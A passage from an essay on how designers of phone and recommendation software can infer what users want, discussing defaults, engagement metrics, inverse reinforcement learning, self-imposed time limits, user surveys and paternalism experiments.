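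Evidence about how people decide has to come from somewhere other than their choices. Benkert and Netzer suggest tracking people's eyes or their browsing, and a phone could record whether its owner ever opens the second screen. Even with that evidence, finding out what someone prefers may take a great deal of work. For a limited searcher, the planner never needs more than three frames, however many options there are. But for some other ways of deciding, the planner may have to try one fewer than the number of possible rankings, which means 23 frames for four options and more than 3.6 million for ten. Under each frame, the planner has to watch enough choices to piece together a complete ranking.

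### Why a default leaves no trace

The satisficer's case is hopeless because it has a property that Benkert and Netzer call frame cancellation. Suppose the alphabetical list makes our chat-loving owner look as though she likes audiobooks best, and compare her with a second woman who really does like them best. If the designer reverses the list, both women behave identically, and they go on doing so under any other order. In symbols, for any two frames:

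d(d(preference, f₁), f₂) = d(preference, f₂)

Under frame cancellation, each new frame erases the effect of the last one, so the preference a person shows under any frame might be her true one. If it is, that frame suits her perfectly and the designer has no reason to change it. Benkert and Netzer prove that when frame cancellation holds, no amount of data can show that any frame is worse than another.

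In the extreme case, a phone owner always keeps the default setting. She leaves the 10 p.m. delay on if it came switched on and off if it came switched off, whether she would love the delay or hate it. A designer therefore can't learn from her choices whether she would like it, even after observing them under both defaults.

### Counting the default-followers

A company with many customers is in a slightly better position, because not all of them follow the default. In *Which Way To Nudge?*, Goldin (2015) worked out what can be learned from those who don't, using an imaginary sandwich shop that gives away apples and oranges and keeps one of the baskets nearer the till. To apply his figures to phones, suppose a company sends half its customers, chosen at random, phones with the delay switched on, and the other half phones with it switched off. In the first group, 80% end up with the delay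 on. In the second group, 40% do, because they turned it on in the settings.

Those 40% evidently want the delay and would have kept it if it had come switched on. The 20% who turned it off evidently don't want it. Because the company assigned the phones at random, the same proportions should hold in both groups, so 40% of all customers end up with the delay whatever the default, and 20% end up without it. The remaining 40% are default-followers, who keep whichever setting the phone came with.

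The company's decision affects only the followers, because everyone else gets what they want either way. The right default is therefore the one that most followers would prefer. If they resemble the other customers, two thirds of them want the delay (40 out of 60) and it should come switched on. But they may not resemble the others, and the answer changes quickly:

| Followers who want the delay | Customers with the wrong setting if it comes on | Customers with the wrong setting if it comes off |
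|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 13% | 27% |
| Half | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 28% | 12% |

Thaler and Sunstein once suggested, as a rule of thumb, picking the default that the fewest people opt out of. When few opt out, they reasoned, "more people are sufficiently satisfied to leave it in place". By this rule the delay should be on by default, since only 20% of customers then change the setting, against 40% when it is off by default. Goldin objects that followers never opt out of anything, so opt-out counts reflect only the preferences of customers whom the default doesn't affect. A designer using the rule would turn the delay on even if every follower would be better off without it.

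Knowing what most customers want would not be enough either. If 30% of followers want the delay, they make up 12% of all customers. Together with the 40% who always choose it, they form a 52% majority in favour. Yet having the delay off by default leaves fewer than half as many people with the wrong setting as having it on by default.

Opt-outs do matter when changing the setting is a nuisance. When 30% of followers want the delay, switching it on by default leaves 28 of every 100 customers with the wrong setting, while 20 change it themselves. Leaving it off by default leaves 12 with the wrong setting, while 40 change it. Off is still the better default as long as living with the wrong setting is more than 1.25 times as bad as changing it, which is surely true of a setting people live with every night.

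People who follow a default probably differ from everyone else. Goldin suggests that people resist a default more easily when they have made the same decision before, are better educated, or have fewer money worries competing for their attention. All of these things also affect what people want. A customer who looks for the delay in the settings has probably been worrying about her sleep, while one who never opens them may have no trouble sleeping or be too exhausted to care.

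### What the arithmetic takes for granted

*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) sets out four assumptions behind this kind of calculation. First, what people want must not depend on the default. Second, the groups facing each default must be alike. Random assignment guarantees this, but selling phones with the delay on in one country and off in another would not. Third, anyone who would choose the same option under either default must prefer that option. Fourth, nobody may systematically defy the default by turning the delay off because it started on and turning it on because it started off.

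Plenty of teenagers would turn off a bedtime setting because their phone had chosen it for them. Suppose that 10% of customers are defiers like this. The same 80% and 40% would then come from a different population, in which 30% always want the delay, 10% never do, 50% follow the default and 10% defy it. Among the customers whose choice doesn't depend on the default, three quarters want the delay, but the company would have estimated two thirds. The error is always towards an even split, because half of the defiers are counted as supporters of the delay and half as opponents.

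The company's uncertainty about its customers as a whole grows much more. The share who want the delay is between 40% and 80% if nobody defies the default, but could be anywhere from 20% to 100% if some people might. Goldin and Reck show that most people can prefer one option even when most choose the other under both defaults.

For a phone, the assumption about people who choose consistently is probably the shakiest. An owner might turn off the delay at 11 p.m. whenever it is on by default, because she wants to watch videos, and never turn it on herself. She makes the same choice under both defaults, so the calculation counts her among those who don't want the delay, though at breakfast she says she wants it badly. Goldin and Reck acknowledge the problem, and give a case in which people who ignore the default are impatient whatever the default is. Their method removes only the distortion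 that comes from the default.

### Finding out what followers want

If the company could ask its customers to choose with no default, it could work out what the followers want. Goldin uses the term "revelatory frame" for a situation in which people choose according to their true preferences. For the phone, this might be a set-up screen that preselects nothing and requires an answer. Suppose that 52% of a third random group choose the delay on such a screen. Customers who always want it account for 40 percentage points, so the other 12 must come from the followers, who are 40% of customers. Then 30% of followers want the delay, so it should be off by default.

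This calculation magnifies mistakes. Suppose 10% of customers accept the delay on the set-up screen only because it seems the responsible answer. The company would then see 62% in favour, estimate support among followers at 55%, and choose the wrong default. A customer's answer may also depend on whether the screen appears at noon or at eleven at night.

Goldin and Reck offer another method for cases where no such frame exists. The designer makes the default easier to resist and sees what people do. Suppose the company moves the switch for the delay from a submenu to the lock screen. Now 66% of those whose phones came with the delay on end up with it, as do 46% of those whose phones came with it off. The share of customers who always have the delay has risen from 40% to 46%, and the share who never do has risen from 20% to 34%. Of the 20% of customers who have stopped following the default,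 those who wanted the delay make up 6 points and those who did not make up 14. This is direct evidence about former followers, and a company can gather it without asking anyone. It doesn't show what the 20% who still follow the default want, and they may differ from the other customers.

The third possibility is to compare followers with similar people who are not followers. Goldin and Reck tried this on records from the American employer whose pension enrolment rose from 49% to 86% when joining became the default. Those figures imply that 63% of employees chose the same way under either rule, and that 78% of those wanted to be in the plan. Under the four assumptions alone, the share of followers who wanted to be in the plan could be anywhere from none to all.

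To narrow this down, Goldin and Reck first assumed that followers have the same wishes as other employees of the same pay, age, sex and race. On that assumption, 71% of followers wanted the pension. They then tried a model in which people follow the default when they have too little at stake to bother choosing, and the estimate fell to 56%, with a margin of error that included 50%. Automatic enrolment looks right on both estimates, but only just on the lower one. The enrolment records don't show which model is correct.

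In the records, among employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000, most of those who ignored the default preferred to stay out of the plan. Many of them probably judged the financial benefit correctly, because employees could keep the firm's contributions only if they stayed for two years, and the groups least keen on the pension were also the most likely to leave before then. An observer might mistake their choice for youthful impatience.

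Goldin suspects that pensions and organ donation became the standard examples of nudging because the right direction seems so obvious in both. Most defaults are more like those for car insurance, where the better policy depends on how a driver feels about money and risk. In the 1990s New Jersey gave drivers a cheaper policy with a limited right to sue unless they asked for the full right, while Pennsylvania gave them the full right unless they asked for the cheaper policy. A delay on a phone seems closer to car insurance than to pensions.

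### Six reasons to watch a video for twelve seconds

Most of what a social media company knows about its users is how they engage with posts. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified version of the formula that such companies use to decide what to show. The formula gives a weight of one to the predicted chance that a user will like a post, three to the chance that she will comment on it and ten to the chance that she will share it. It adds points for the time she is likely to spend on the post and subtracts points for probable clickbait, low-quality news and fake accounts. The predictions are based mainly on how similar users have responded to similar posts.

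Brown asks what this kind of data reveals about a user who scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. She may enjoy videos like the second and want more of them. It may have caught her eye even though she has no preference between the two, or even though she thinks such videos are a waste of time and would rather see more like the one she skipped. She may think both kinds are a waste of time and want something else. She may have watched the second video because she hated it, or not watched it at all because her husband had started talking to her. In every case the app records twelve seconds and will probably show her more videos like the second.

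The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that nobody can infer a person's preferences from behaviour alone. Brown gives the example of a smoker lighting a cigarette, who may be enjoying a reward she thinks she has earned or may be ashamed of having bought another packet. An observer sees the same thing either way. Sen thought that economists needed "other sources of information, including introspection and discussion". If anything, the problem is worse for video apps, because someone who stops scrolling for a few seconds has hardly decided anything, whereas the smoker at least went to a shop and paid.

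Some of the six cases don't support Brown's conclusion that current recommendation systems frustrate people's second-order desires by design. A husband interrupts other videos as well as cookery videos, so over several months his interruptions will average out. To find out whether a video holds people only because of its garish opening frame, the company can change the frame and see whether they still stop. But two users who watch the same hour of video may leave the same record for as long as they both keep watching, even if one is glad of the hour and the other thinks it wasted. More viewing data won't help a designer of steering software tell these two users apart, which is the distinction the designer most needs to make.

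### When more viewing means less value

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Raghavan (2022) describes a model, built with Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, in which a social media company with the best intentions still goes wrong because it takes what people watch as a sign of what they value. This problem is separate from the one some critics blame, which is that such companies care about advertising revenue instead of their users.

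The user in the model has two selves: an impulsive one, "system 1", that responds to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective one, "system 2", that has her long-term values. The content has a value (what the reflective self gets from each item), a span (how long she goes on getting anything) and a "moreishness" (its pull on the impulsive self). If she had only a reflective self, she would leave as soon as the content was worth less to her than whatever else she could be doing. But she stays for as long as the impulsive self finds the current item appealing, so she often stays too long, and the company mistakes the extra time for enjoyment.

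A user can spend longer on a feed that is worth less to her, as an example with invented numbers shows. If sleep is worth one point a minute to her, a feed of long interviews might give her three points a minute for ten minutes, after which she loses interest and stops watching two minutes later. She gains 30 points and loses 12 points of sleep, for a net gain of 18. A feed of short clips gives her two points a minute for ten minutes, then keeps her watching for another half hour that gives her nothing. She gains 20 points and loses 40, for a net loss of 20. A company that judges the feeds by viewing time will show her the clips, because she watches them for 40 minutes and the interviews for only 12.

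Engagement can also mislead a designer when the user's will is not weak. Raghavan gives the example of someone looking for a video tutorial. A clear one takes three minutes and is worth ten points a minute, while a series of muddled ones takes twelve minutes and is worth two points a minute. After subtracting one point for each minute spent, the clear tutorial leaves her 27 points ahead and the muddled series 12. Her reflective self makes the choices in both cases, and she never watches for too long. The company still sees four times as much engagement with the worse product. A limit on scrolling would not help her, because she needs a better tutorial.

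Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan prove that, for some kinds of content, a company can maximise engagement and still leave users nearly as well off as possible. Their analogy for such content is salad, and their analogy for content that people consume to excess is junk food. In the simplest form of their model, a company cannot tell from viewing figures alone which kind it is serving.

Other data may help a designer tell whether people keep watching because they value the videos or because the videos are moreish. Surveys can help, and so can records of how often people come back, since a decision to open the app tomorrow is less impulsive than a decision to watch one more clip, though still partly impulsive. Raghavan also suggests turning off autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. If people then watch much less of some kind of video, it was probably moreish. This is a sensible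 test, but autoplay is a default, and some viewers may simply follow the default. If they stop watching only because the next video no longer starts, their stopping reveals no more about their wishes than their watching did.

The model also assumes that the reflective self's values are the user's real ones, which philosophers and economists dispute. A company that fitted the model to the viewing data of the man who enjoys his videos after a late shift might conclude that he needed help.

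### Preference or error

A designer who doesn't know which of a user's choices are mistakes may be unable to infer what she prefers, as Benkert and Netzer show with an example that has two options and two frames. Suppose the options are sleep and videos, and the frames are noon and 11 p.m. On one theory, the user chooses what she truly prefers at noon and the opposite at 11 p.m. On a rival theory, she chooses what she prefers at 11 p.m. and the opposite at noon, when she is trying to sound sensible. If the designer knew which theory was correct, a single choice would reveal her preference. But if she picks sleep at noon and videos at 11 p.m., the first theory implies that she prefers sleep and the second that she prefers videos. Both theories fit her choices perfectly, and seeing her make the same choices again would not help the designer decide between them.

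Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed how general this problem is in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), a paper on inverse reinforcement learning, in which machines learn what people want by watching them. They divide the explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which represents how she turns her wants into actions, including her biases and lapses. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. Many different pairs produce exactly the same behaviour, so even an observer who knew what she would do in every possible situation could not tell from that alone which pair was hers.

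Suppose a phone's owner deletes an app at noon every day and reinstalls it at eleven at night. Her behaviour is consistent with three absurd explanations: she is perfectly rational and wants exactly this routine, she is perfectly irrational and always does the opposite of what she wants, or she wants nothing and acts from habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't help an observer choose among these explanations. The absurd ones are about as simple as any explanation of her behaviour can be, because once an observer has described what she does, it takes very little more to add that she wanted to do it. The true explanation is likely to be longer, since it has to describe her complicated values and her complicated weaknesses separately, so an observer who went by simplicity would tend to pick an absurd one.

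People regularly work out what their friends want by relying on assumptions, such as that hardly anyone wants the opposite of everything they do and that tired people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observing behaviour cannot supply those assumptions. Benkert and Netzer reach the same conclusion about nudges. A planner who assumes nothing about which choices are mistakes can never rank two frames that lead a person to choose differently.

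Some of the assumptions that restore inference are much easier for a designer to check than others. A theory of how people decide, such as limited search, is fairly easy to test against records of what they look at. The assumption that people who follow the default resemble other users of the same age and income is harder to test, although the company could make the default easier to resist and see whether those who stop following it choose as predicted. Showing that certain choices are free of error is harder still. Goldin suggests looking at choices that people make with more time, with advice or after long experience. For the phone, that might mean trusting what its owner decides about the delay after living with it for six months, which seems reasonable unless she has merely got used to it by then.

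A designer can also rely on Hausman's rules of thumb about what is good for most people, though the designer, not the user, then supplies the missing premise. Or the designer can take the phone's owner at her word when she says that she wishes she did not want to scroll. But her remark is also behaviour, and an observer could explain it away as easily as the rest, so using it as evidence of what she wants requires assuming that she means it.

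## Asking users what they want and letting them bind themselves

The simplest way to find out whether the phone's owner wishes she scrolled less is to ask her. But answering takes little effort, so a designer will have more confidence in her answer if she also acts on it, for example by setting a limit on her own scrolling. Economists call this kind of self-imposed restriction on later choices a commitment device. Researchers have collected both kinds of evidence from thousands of people.

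### News that people would ideally read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built one system that recommends the news people want and another that recommends the news they would like to want. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. Each person rated every article twice on a 100-point scale, for how much they "ACTUALLY" wanted to read it and for how much they would "IDEALLY" want to. The second rating comes close to a second-order desire, although some people may have understood the question as asking what a good citizen reads.

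The researchers used these ratings to train software to predict how much a person would actually and ideally want to read ten of the articles, given their reactions to the other 42. They then recruited 6,488 new people, collected their reactions to the 42 articles, and randomly assigned each person one of three recommendations: the article the software predicted they would most want to read, the one it predicted they would ideally most want to read, or a random one of the ten. Everyone then read the recommended article, even if they would have preferred another.

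For many people the software chose the same article on both criteria, so the main comparison covers only the 2,504 people for whom it chose different articles. Typically, one was something like a paternity scandal and the other something like personal finance tips.

| | Recommended what they actually wanted | Recommended what they ideally wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
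| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart (out of 7) | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People can evidently tell what they enjoy from what they think is good for them, and by their own account, a company that counted only clicks would have picked the wrong system. But the experiment compares one kind of statement with another. Someone who says she would ideally read about pensions will probably also say that reading about them did her good, whether or not she then saves anything. Nobody paid or had to come back the next day. Each person also read only one short article, which is weak evidence of how they would feel after a month of worthy ones.

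Khambatta and colleagues hope that software can learn each person's own ideals, but their training data give only modest support for this. If everyone had been recommended the article with the highest average "ideal" rating, people would have rated it 65 on average, and personalising the choice raised this only to 68. Personalising by what people actually wanted raised the rating from 52 to 59. So people's ideals seem to have varied less than their wants, at least for these ten articles. Perhaps most people do share the ideal of being solvent and well informed, or perhaps they gave the answers they thought sounded better.

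### Limits people set for themselves

For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Participants installed an app that recorded their Android phone use. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set a daily time limit for any other app, starting the next day. When the time ran out, the phone closed the app. Some people could then get more time immediately, some had to wait up to 20 minutes for it, and the rest had to stop until the following day.

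Although nobody was paid to set a limit, 89% of the group at some point set one tight enough that it would have cut into their usual use, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks of the study. Over 12 weeks, they spent 22 minutes a day less than the control group on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, a fall of 16%. About 12 of those minutes went to other apps, on which they had been less likely to set limits.

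A limit is better evidence than a survey answer because setting one can leave the user worse off. Someone who is content with his scrolling gains nothing from a limit, and it may cut him off in the middle of something he wants to do. The people with a clear reason to set one expect to feel a desire tomorrow that they don't want to act on. That wish not to act on a desire is very nearly what Frankfurt meant by a second-order volition. When the researchers offered to pay participants to do without the feature for three weeks, the average participant turned down $4.20 to keep it, and 58% would have given up at least some money.

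The limits also revealed demand that a survey had missed. Before the experiment, only 23% of participants said they were moderately or very interested in setting limits on their apps, and 34% said they were not interested at all. A company relying on those answers might have decided that the feature wasn't worth building.

Novelty is the easiest explanation to dismiss for why people might have used the limits without wanting them. In the final week, six weeks after the last survey, participants with access to limits were still spending 19 fewer minutes a day on the six apps.

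It is harder to rule out that they were trying to please the experimenters, who had asked them how much time they would ideally spend on each app and then encouraged them to set limits to match. A gym experiment gives some reason to suspect this. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) let 1,248 gym members choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second offer can never pay more than the first, so one would expect people to take it only to motivate themselves to exercise, and 49% took it. The researchers also offered $80 on condition that people went *fewer* than a certain number of times. Between 27% and 34% took that offer, depending on the number, though presumably few gym members want help going less. About half of those who committed to going more also committed to going less.

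People who took the contracts to exercise more showed no more sign of a self-control problem than those who refused. The researchers suspect that many people misjudge such offers or feel some pressure to accept them. They estimate that takers ended up between $8 and $19 worse off on average, partly because many missed the target and lost the $80.

Allcott and colleagues give three reasons why their results are more trustworthy. Their participants set and kept limits for 12 weeks, whereas the gym members made a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. The value the phone users placed on a second commitment device, a payment for reducing their screen time, implied even larger self-control problems. And the people who set tight limits tended to be those who had said they used their phones too much. These are good replies to the objection that people set limits carelessly or out of politeness.

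None of this evidence rules out guilt as the motive. A woman who thinks that respectable adults don't watch videos at midnight might set a limit, keep it for 12 weeks, give up money for it and describe herself as addicted, all without caring much about the lost sleep. People with access to limits were more inclined to say that their phones made their lives better, but relief from guilt could also explain that, and their overall well-being hardly changed.

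Participants were also divided in what they wanted. If they had kept to every limit they set, they would have cut 53 minutes a day from their usual use. They cut much less, mainly because they kept asking for more time when a limit ran out. Yet only about 4% gave up the limits for good, though all participants could have. Most of those who asked for extra time at night must have left the limit in place the next day, which suggests that they still wanted it. Without that evidence, there might be no way to say whether what they wanted in the morning or what they wanted in the evening should take priority.

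A designer can conclude much less when a user has *not* set a limit. The user may not expect to need one, since people tend to underestimate how much they will use their phones (the control group did so by about 4%, even after the researchers reminded them of their recent use). Or she may know that she scrolls too much but still want to be reachable if a friend is in trouble.

### Misjudging one's own reasons

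If people don't know what they want, their answers and the limits they set for themselves aren't worth much. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should trust what users say less. They had GPT-5 write 16 imaginary emails to a project manager, which varied in whether they were urgent, hard to answer, routine, or from somebody important. Then they showed 50 office workers 15 pairs each and asked which email in each pair they would rather have an AI system draft a reply to.

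Participants tended to choose the emails that were harder to answer. Across the 16 emails, the correlation between difficulty and being chosen was about 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect match, while the correlation between urgency and being chosen was about zero. Yet when asked afterwards to rank the four features by importance, the participants put urgency first.

Lai and colleagues then tested how much this mistake would reduce the accuracy of a designer's predictions. They wrote a rule that predicted people's choices by weighting the features as the participants had ranked them, with 40% for urgency and 30% for effort. Its predictions were right 57.7% of the time. A rule that weighted all four features equally did better, at 58.9%, and a rule based on the choices people had made, which gave urgency no weight, reached 61.3%.

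These results are weaker than the researchers' phrase "complete preference inversion" suggests. Participants thought urgency and effort almost equally important, giving them average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18, but the researchers turned this small difference into 40% against 30%. The gap between the stated rule and the naive one was only about nine choices out of 750. The most accurate rule also had an advantage, because its weights came from the same people's choices. Nobody in the study had a real email to answer, so the "behaviour" was itself a series of answers to hypothetical questions.

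Other evidence shows that people generally have some insight into their own reasons. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes that differed in nine respects, such as size and traffic noise, and then said how much each had mattered to them. The correlation between their answers and what their choices implied averaged 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. For choices between films it was 0.57. About half of the participants in the studies of homes went by a single feature, which is easy to report, but the others did nearly as well. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices and were paid to guess their reasons. However, 100 choices with the features laid out in a list is an easier test than 15 choices between imaginary emails, and the phone's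 owner at 11 p.m. has no such list.

Users can also predict what they will like. The film site MovieLens asked its members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, found 551 cases in which a member later saw and rated the film. The members' forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with their eventual ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.59 for the best software the researchers could train on up to 33 million ratings. The software predicted at least as well as the members for old films with many ratings. For other films, members seem to have had information that the site lacked, such as that a trailer had bored them.

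All three studies concern what people choose or like, which is different from a second-order desire. An unwilling addict's statement that he wants to stop may be true even though it predicts his next dose very badly. The "ideal" ratings in the news experiment would also have predicted behaviour badly, since fewer people chose the articles they ideally wanted. So although Lai and colleagues scored their rules by how well they predicted behaviour, failing that test is no objection to a report of a second-order desire.

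Their finding does affect what a designer should ask. Suppose the phone's owner says she scrolls because she is bored, when she is lonely. She is wrong about the cause but can still be right that she wishes she didn't scroll. A designer who believed her on both points would offer her an audiobook, which would do nothing for the loneliness. It would be wiser to ask her what she wants and look for the cause in her behaviour.

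The study's explanations for people's mistakes are more worrying. One is that wanting help with an urgent email sounds more professional than wanting to avoid a tedious one. "I wish I scrolled less" sounds respectable in the same way. The other is that stressful moments come to mind more easily. Participants mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing, but in 66% of their reflections afterwards. If a designer asks about last month's scrolling, a user may remember only the two worst nights.

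A question can produce the desire it was meant to detect. Brown imagines a frustrated lawyer who realises that she wants to be a painter only when a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself in law. He thinks a wish formed this way can still be authentically hers. But if designers ask a million phone users whether they would like to scroll less, some will be considering this for the first time and will need more time to think than it takes to tap "yes".

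### How platforms use the answers

Large platforms already use survey answers to help rank posts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, drawing on a workshop with people from seven platforms, five of which used it. The platform asks a small random sample of users about a particular post, with a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" It trains a model on the replies to predict how any user would answer about any post. The predicted answer then counts towards the post's rank, alongside the predicted clicks and comments.

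Surveying a random sample of users has an advantage over counting clicks and comments, most of which come from a small minority. But a given user may never see the survey question, in which case the platform ranks her feed by predicting her answer, largely from other people's answers. On one platform, the correlation between predicted and real answers was typically about 0.2, so the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation in answers.

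The wording of a question affects users' answers a good deal, which gives the company a lot of discretion. Users answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry. They also tend to give almost anything four or five points out of five, so YouTube once offered a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Users' answers are no longer a check on the designer if the platform tries out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change, which Cunningham and colleagues note is possible.

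These surveys can improve a feed. When Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to the "worth your time" question, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. But the surveys seem unlikely to help someone who scrolls too much. She might truthfully say that each of sixty clips was worth thirty seconds, and then regret the half hour. Asking about her experience as a whole would come closer to capturing that regret, but few ranking changes affect those answers enough for a platform to notice. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after it began to favour posts that led to "meaningful social interaction", and found no difference in their general well-being.

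More recent work gives the answers a larger role. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) proposes ranking videos with a model that learns from abundant clicks and viewing times but is aligned with the few questionnaire replies, on the grounds that these directly reflect "the user's true satisfaction". That description is generous, because the answers change with the wording of the questions.

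Few users respond when asked. MovieLens prompted its members for forecasts three million times, and they ignored 98.8% of the prompts. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports very low response to weekly surveys on a live news service, even after the researchers cut them to one question per topic. The researchers were considering paying readers to reply. People who do reply may have more time or stronger opinions than those who don't.

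### Why most people leave the controls alone

Platforms also let users adjust the ranking, with buttons such as "see less like this" or a setting that turns off personal recommendations. On most of the platforms at the workshop, no more than a few percent of users used controls other than choosing whom to follow. A company might conclude that the rest are satisfied.

Figures from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, show why it shouldn't. When users had to opt in to hiding the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so. When the company hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. If the two groups were alike, about 65% of users wanted to see the numbers, fewer than 1% were determined to hide them, and the remaining 34% kept whichever default they were given. So about a third of the users who left the setting alone in the first case would also have left it alone in the second, and their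 inaction is not evidence of what they wanted.

Many people never find the controls, or give up when they do. Young users told Meta that it was "overwhelming to try and change their notification settings". One platform increased use of its controls as much as tenfold with measures such as introducing them to new users, prompting people to try them, or placing them on every post. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on their earlier experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) say that people rarely use the time limits built into phones and apps, partly because companies bury them in menus. By contrast, 89% set limits in their experiment, though they accept that guiding people through the process probably contributed a lot to this.

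The available controls may also be too crude to justify the effort of using them. In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) point out that users can do little beyond muting keywords or spending a long time training the system with their clicks. No keyword covers "videos that keep me up", for example. Changing a setting also takes effort now, while the benefit comes later, so the people who most need to change it may be the most likely to put it off.

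Lazar and colleagues propose building recommendation systems on large language models, so that users could state their goals in plain words. The phone's owner could write "messages from friends at any hour, no videos after ten", then read and correct what the system had recorded about her. This would record her second-order desire far more exactly than a "see less" button. But several participants at the 2024 workshop doubted that people who won't tap a button would write whole sentences.

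To reach these people, Allcott and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to prompt users regularly to consider a time limit, or to turn one on by default and let users change it. A default limit would reach more people, but many would keep it without considering whether they wanted it. If users had to answer a prompt, the designer would at least have their decision as evidence of what they want.

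## How designers put their own ideals in place of the user's

A designer can't learn everything about a user from surveys, limits and prompts. Rizzo and Whitman predicted that designers would fill the gaps with their own preferences, and economists have since observed people doing this in laboratory experiments.

### Three options for a stranger

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, had 303 students in Cologne act as designers. Each decided which sums of money a stranger could choose from. Every option combined a payment that day with another six months later, and taking more money early meant getting less in total. In one round, the options were these:

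| Today | In six months | Total | Designers who withheld it |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €15 | €15 | 5% |
| €2 | €9 | €11 | 15% |
| €4 | €2 | €6 | 31% |

The designers had to leave at least one option available. They could also write the stranger a message, or mark an option with a red asterisk to advise against it, so they did not have to remove an option to express an opinion. Their decisions did not affect their own earnings. Removing an option could not spare the stranger any temptation, because he ranked all three options without knowing which were available and then received the highest-ranked one that was. A designer who removed an option was therefore preventing the stranger from getting something he might want even after hearing advice.

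Designers withheld the least patient option in 33% of comparable rounds. About 38% never withheld anything, while 45% consistently set a minimum level of patience. Interference rose by 2.9 percentage points for each extra euro lost through impatience. One designer explained restricting a stranger's options by saying, "I wanted to protect him from himself." Designers said their restrictions made the stranger better off in 65% of cases and worse off in about a quarter.

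Economists who favour such interference usually justify it on the grounds that immediate rewards are tempting. If the designers had interfered for that reason, they should have interfered less when no money was available immediately. In some rounds, the researchers delayed all the payments by a week. The designers then chose more patiently for themselves and expected strangers to do the same, but they interfered at least as much as before, so they seem to have disapproved of impatience itself.

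A product team could ask itself a similar question. Suppose that at noon, a phone's owner schedules an hour of videos for the following night. A designer who worries only about temptation in the moment should let her watch them. Someone who still wants to add a delay probably just thinks people shouldn't watch videos at night.

In other rounds, the designers learned whether an impatient stranger was happy to be impatient or often regretted it. On average, they let the regretful strangers take €0.31 less today than the happy ones, from a menu that offered up to €5. Such regret is close to a second-order desire, so the designers were responding to the right sort of evidence, but only slightly.

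### Ideals and mistakes

A designer who scrolls until two in the morning and hates it may assume that other people have the same weakness and build in a delay to protect them. Ambuehl and colleagues call this projecting one's mistakes. Another designer, who is asleep by ten and thinks other people should be too, may build in the same delay. She is projecting her ideals, either because she assumes that others share them or because she thinks they ought to.

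If designers mostly project their mistakes, those in the experiment who take early money themselves should be the strictest with strangers, but if they mostly project their ideals, the patient ones should be. Designers who relied on accurate information about the population would be equally strict whatever their own habits.

The patient designers were stricter. Among those who ever withheld anything, the most patient let strangers take about €1 less today than the least patient did, a fifth of the largest possible difference. The designers probably weren't just repeating their earlier answers, because the researchers had measured their patience online several days before, with choices that were hard to compare with those in the laboratory.

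The researchers also made every designer pick a single option for a stranger. The gap between the most and least patient designers then grew to about €1.60, and including designers who had never withheld anything hardly changed the gap. These designers evidently had much the same opinions as the others about what was good for strangers, but were unwilling to impose them.

To tell whether designers were projecting their ideals or their mistakes, Ambuehl and colleagues had to assume that people who act more patiently also tend to have more patient ideals and to fall short of them less. This is plausible on average but will not be true of everyone, since a person who takes the €4 and is ashamed of it may have very demanding ideals. The experiment therefore shows which kind of projection is more common, but some designers may still have been projecting their mistakes.

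The designers also expected strangers to choose as they did themselves. The least patient thought that strangers with a free choice would take about €1.30 more today than the most patient thought they would. This error misled the patient designers about the effect of their own rules. They did not mean to constrain more people than other designers did, but they ended up doing so, because more strangers than they expected wanted the options they had removed. Among designers who withheld options, 29.5% of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people their restrictions would affect, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter. (Most designers overestimated the number, perhaps because people who guess at percentages tend to spread their guesses too evenly.)

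When Ambuehl and colleagues told designers how other people had chosen, the designers' bias did not shrink. This suggests that usage statistics may not correct a company's designers either.

### How far this applies to a product team

The designers in Cologne were students, each deciding alone for one stranger, with a few euros at stake. They removed options outright, whereas most steering software delays or reorders them. Designers at a company work with colleagues, run trials and can see what happens after a change.

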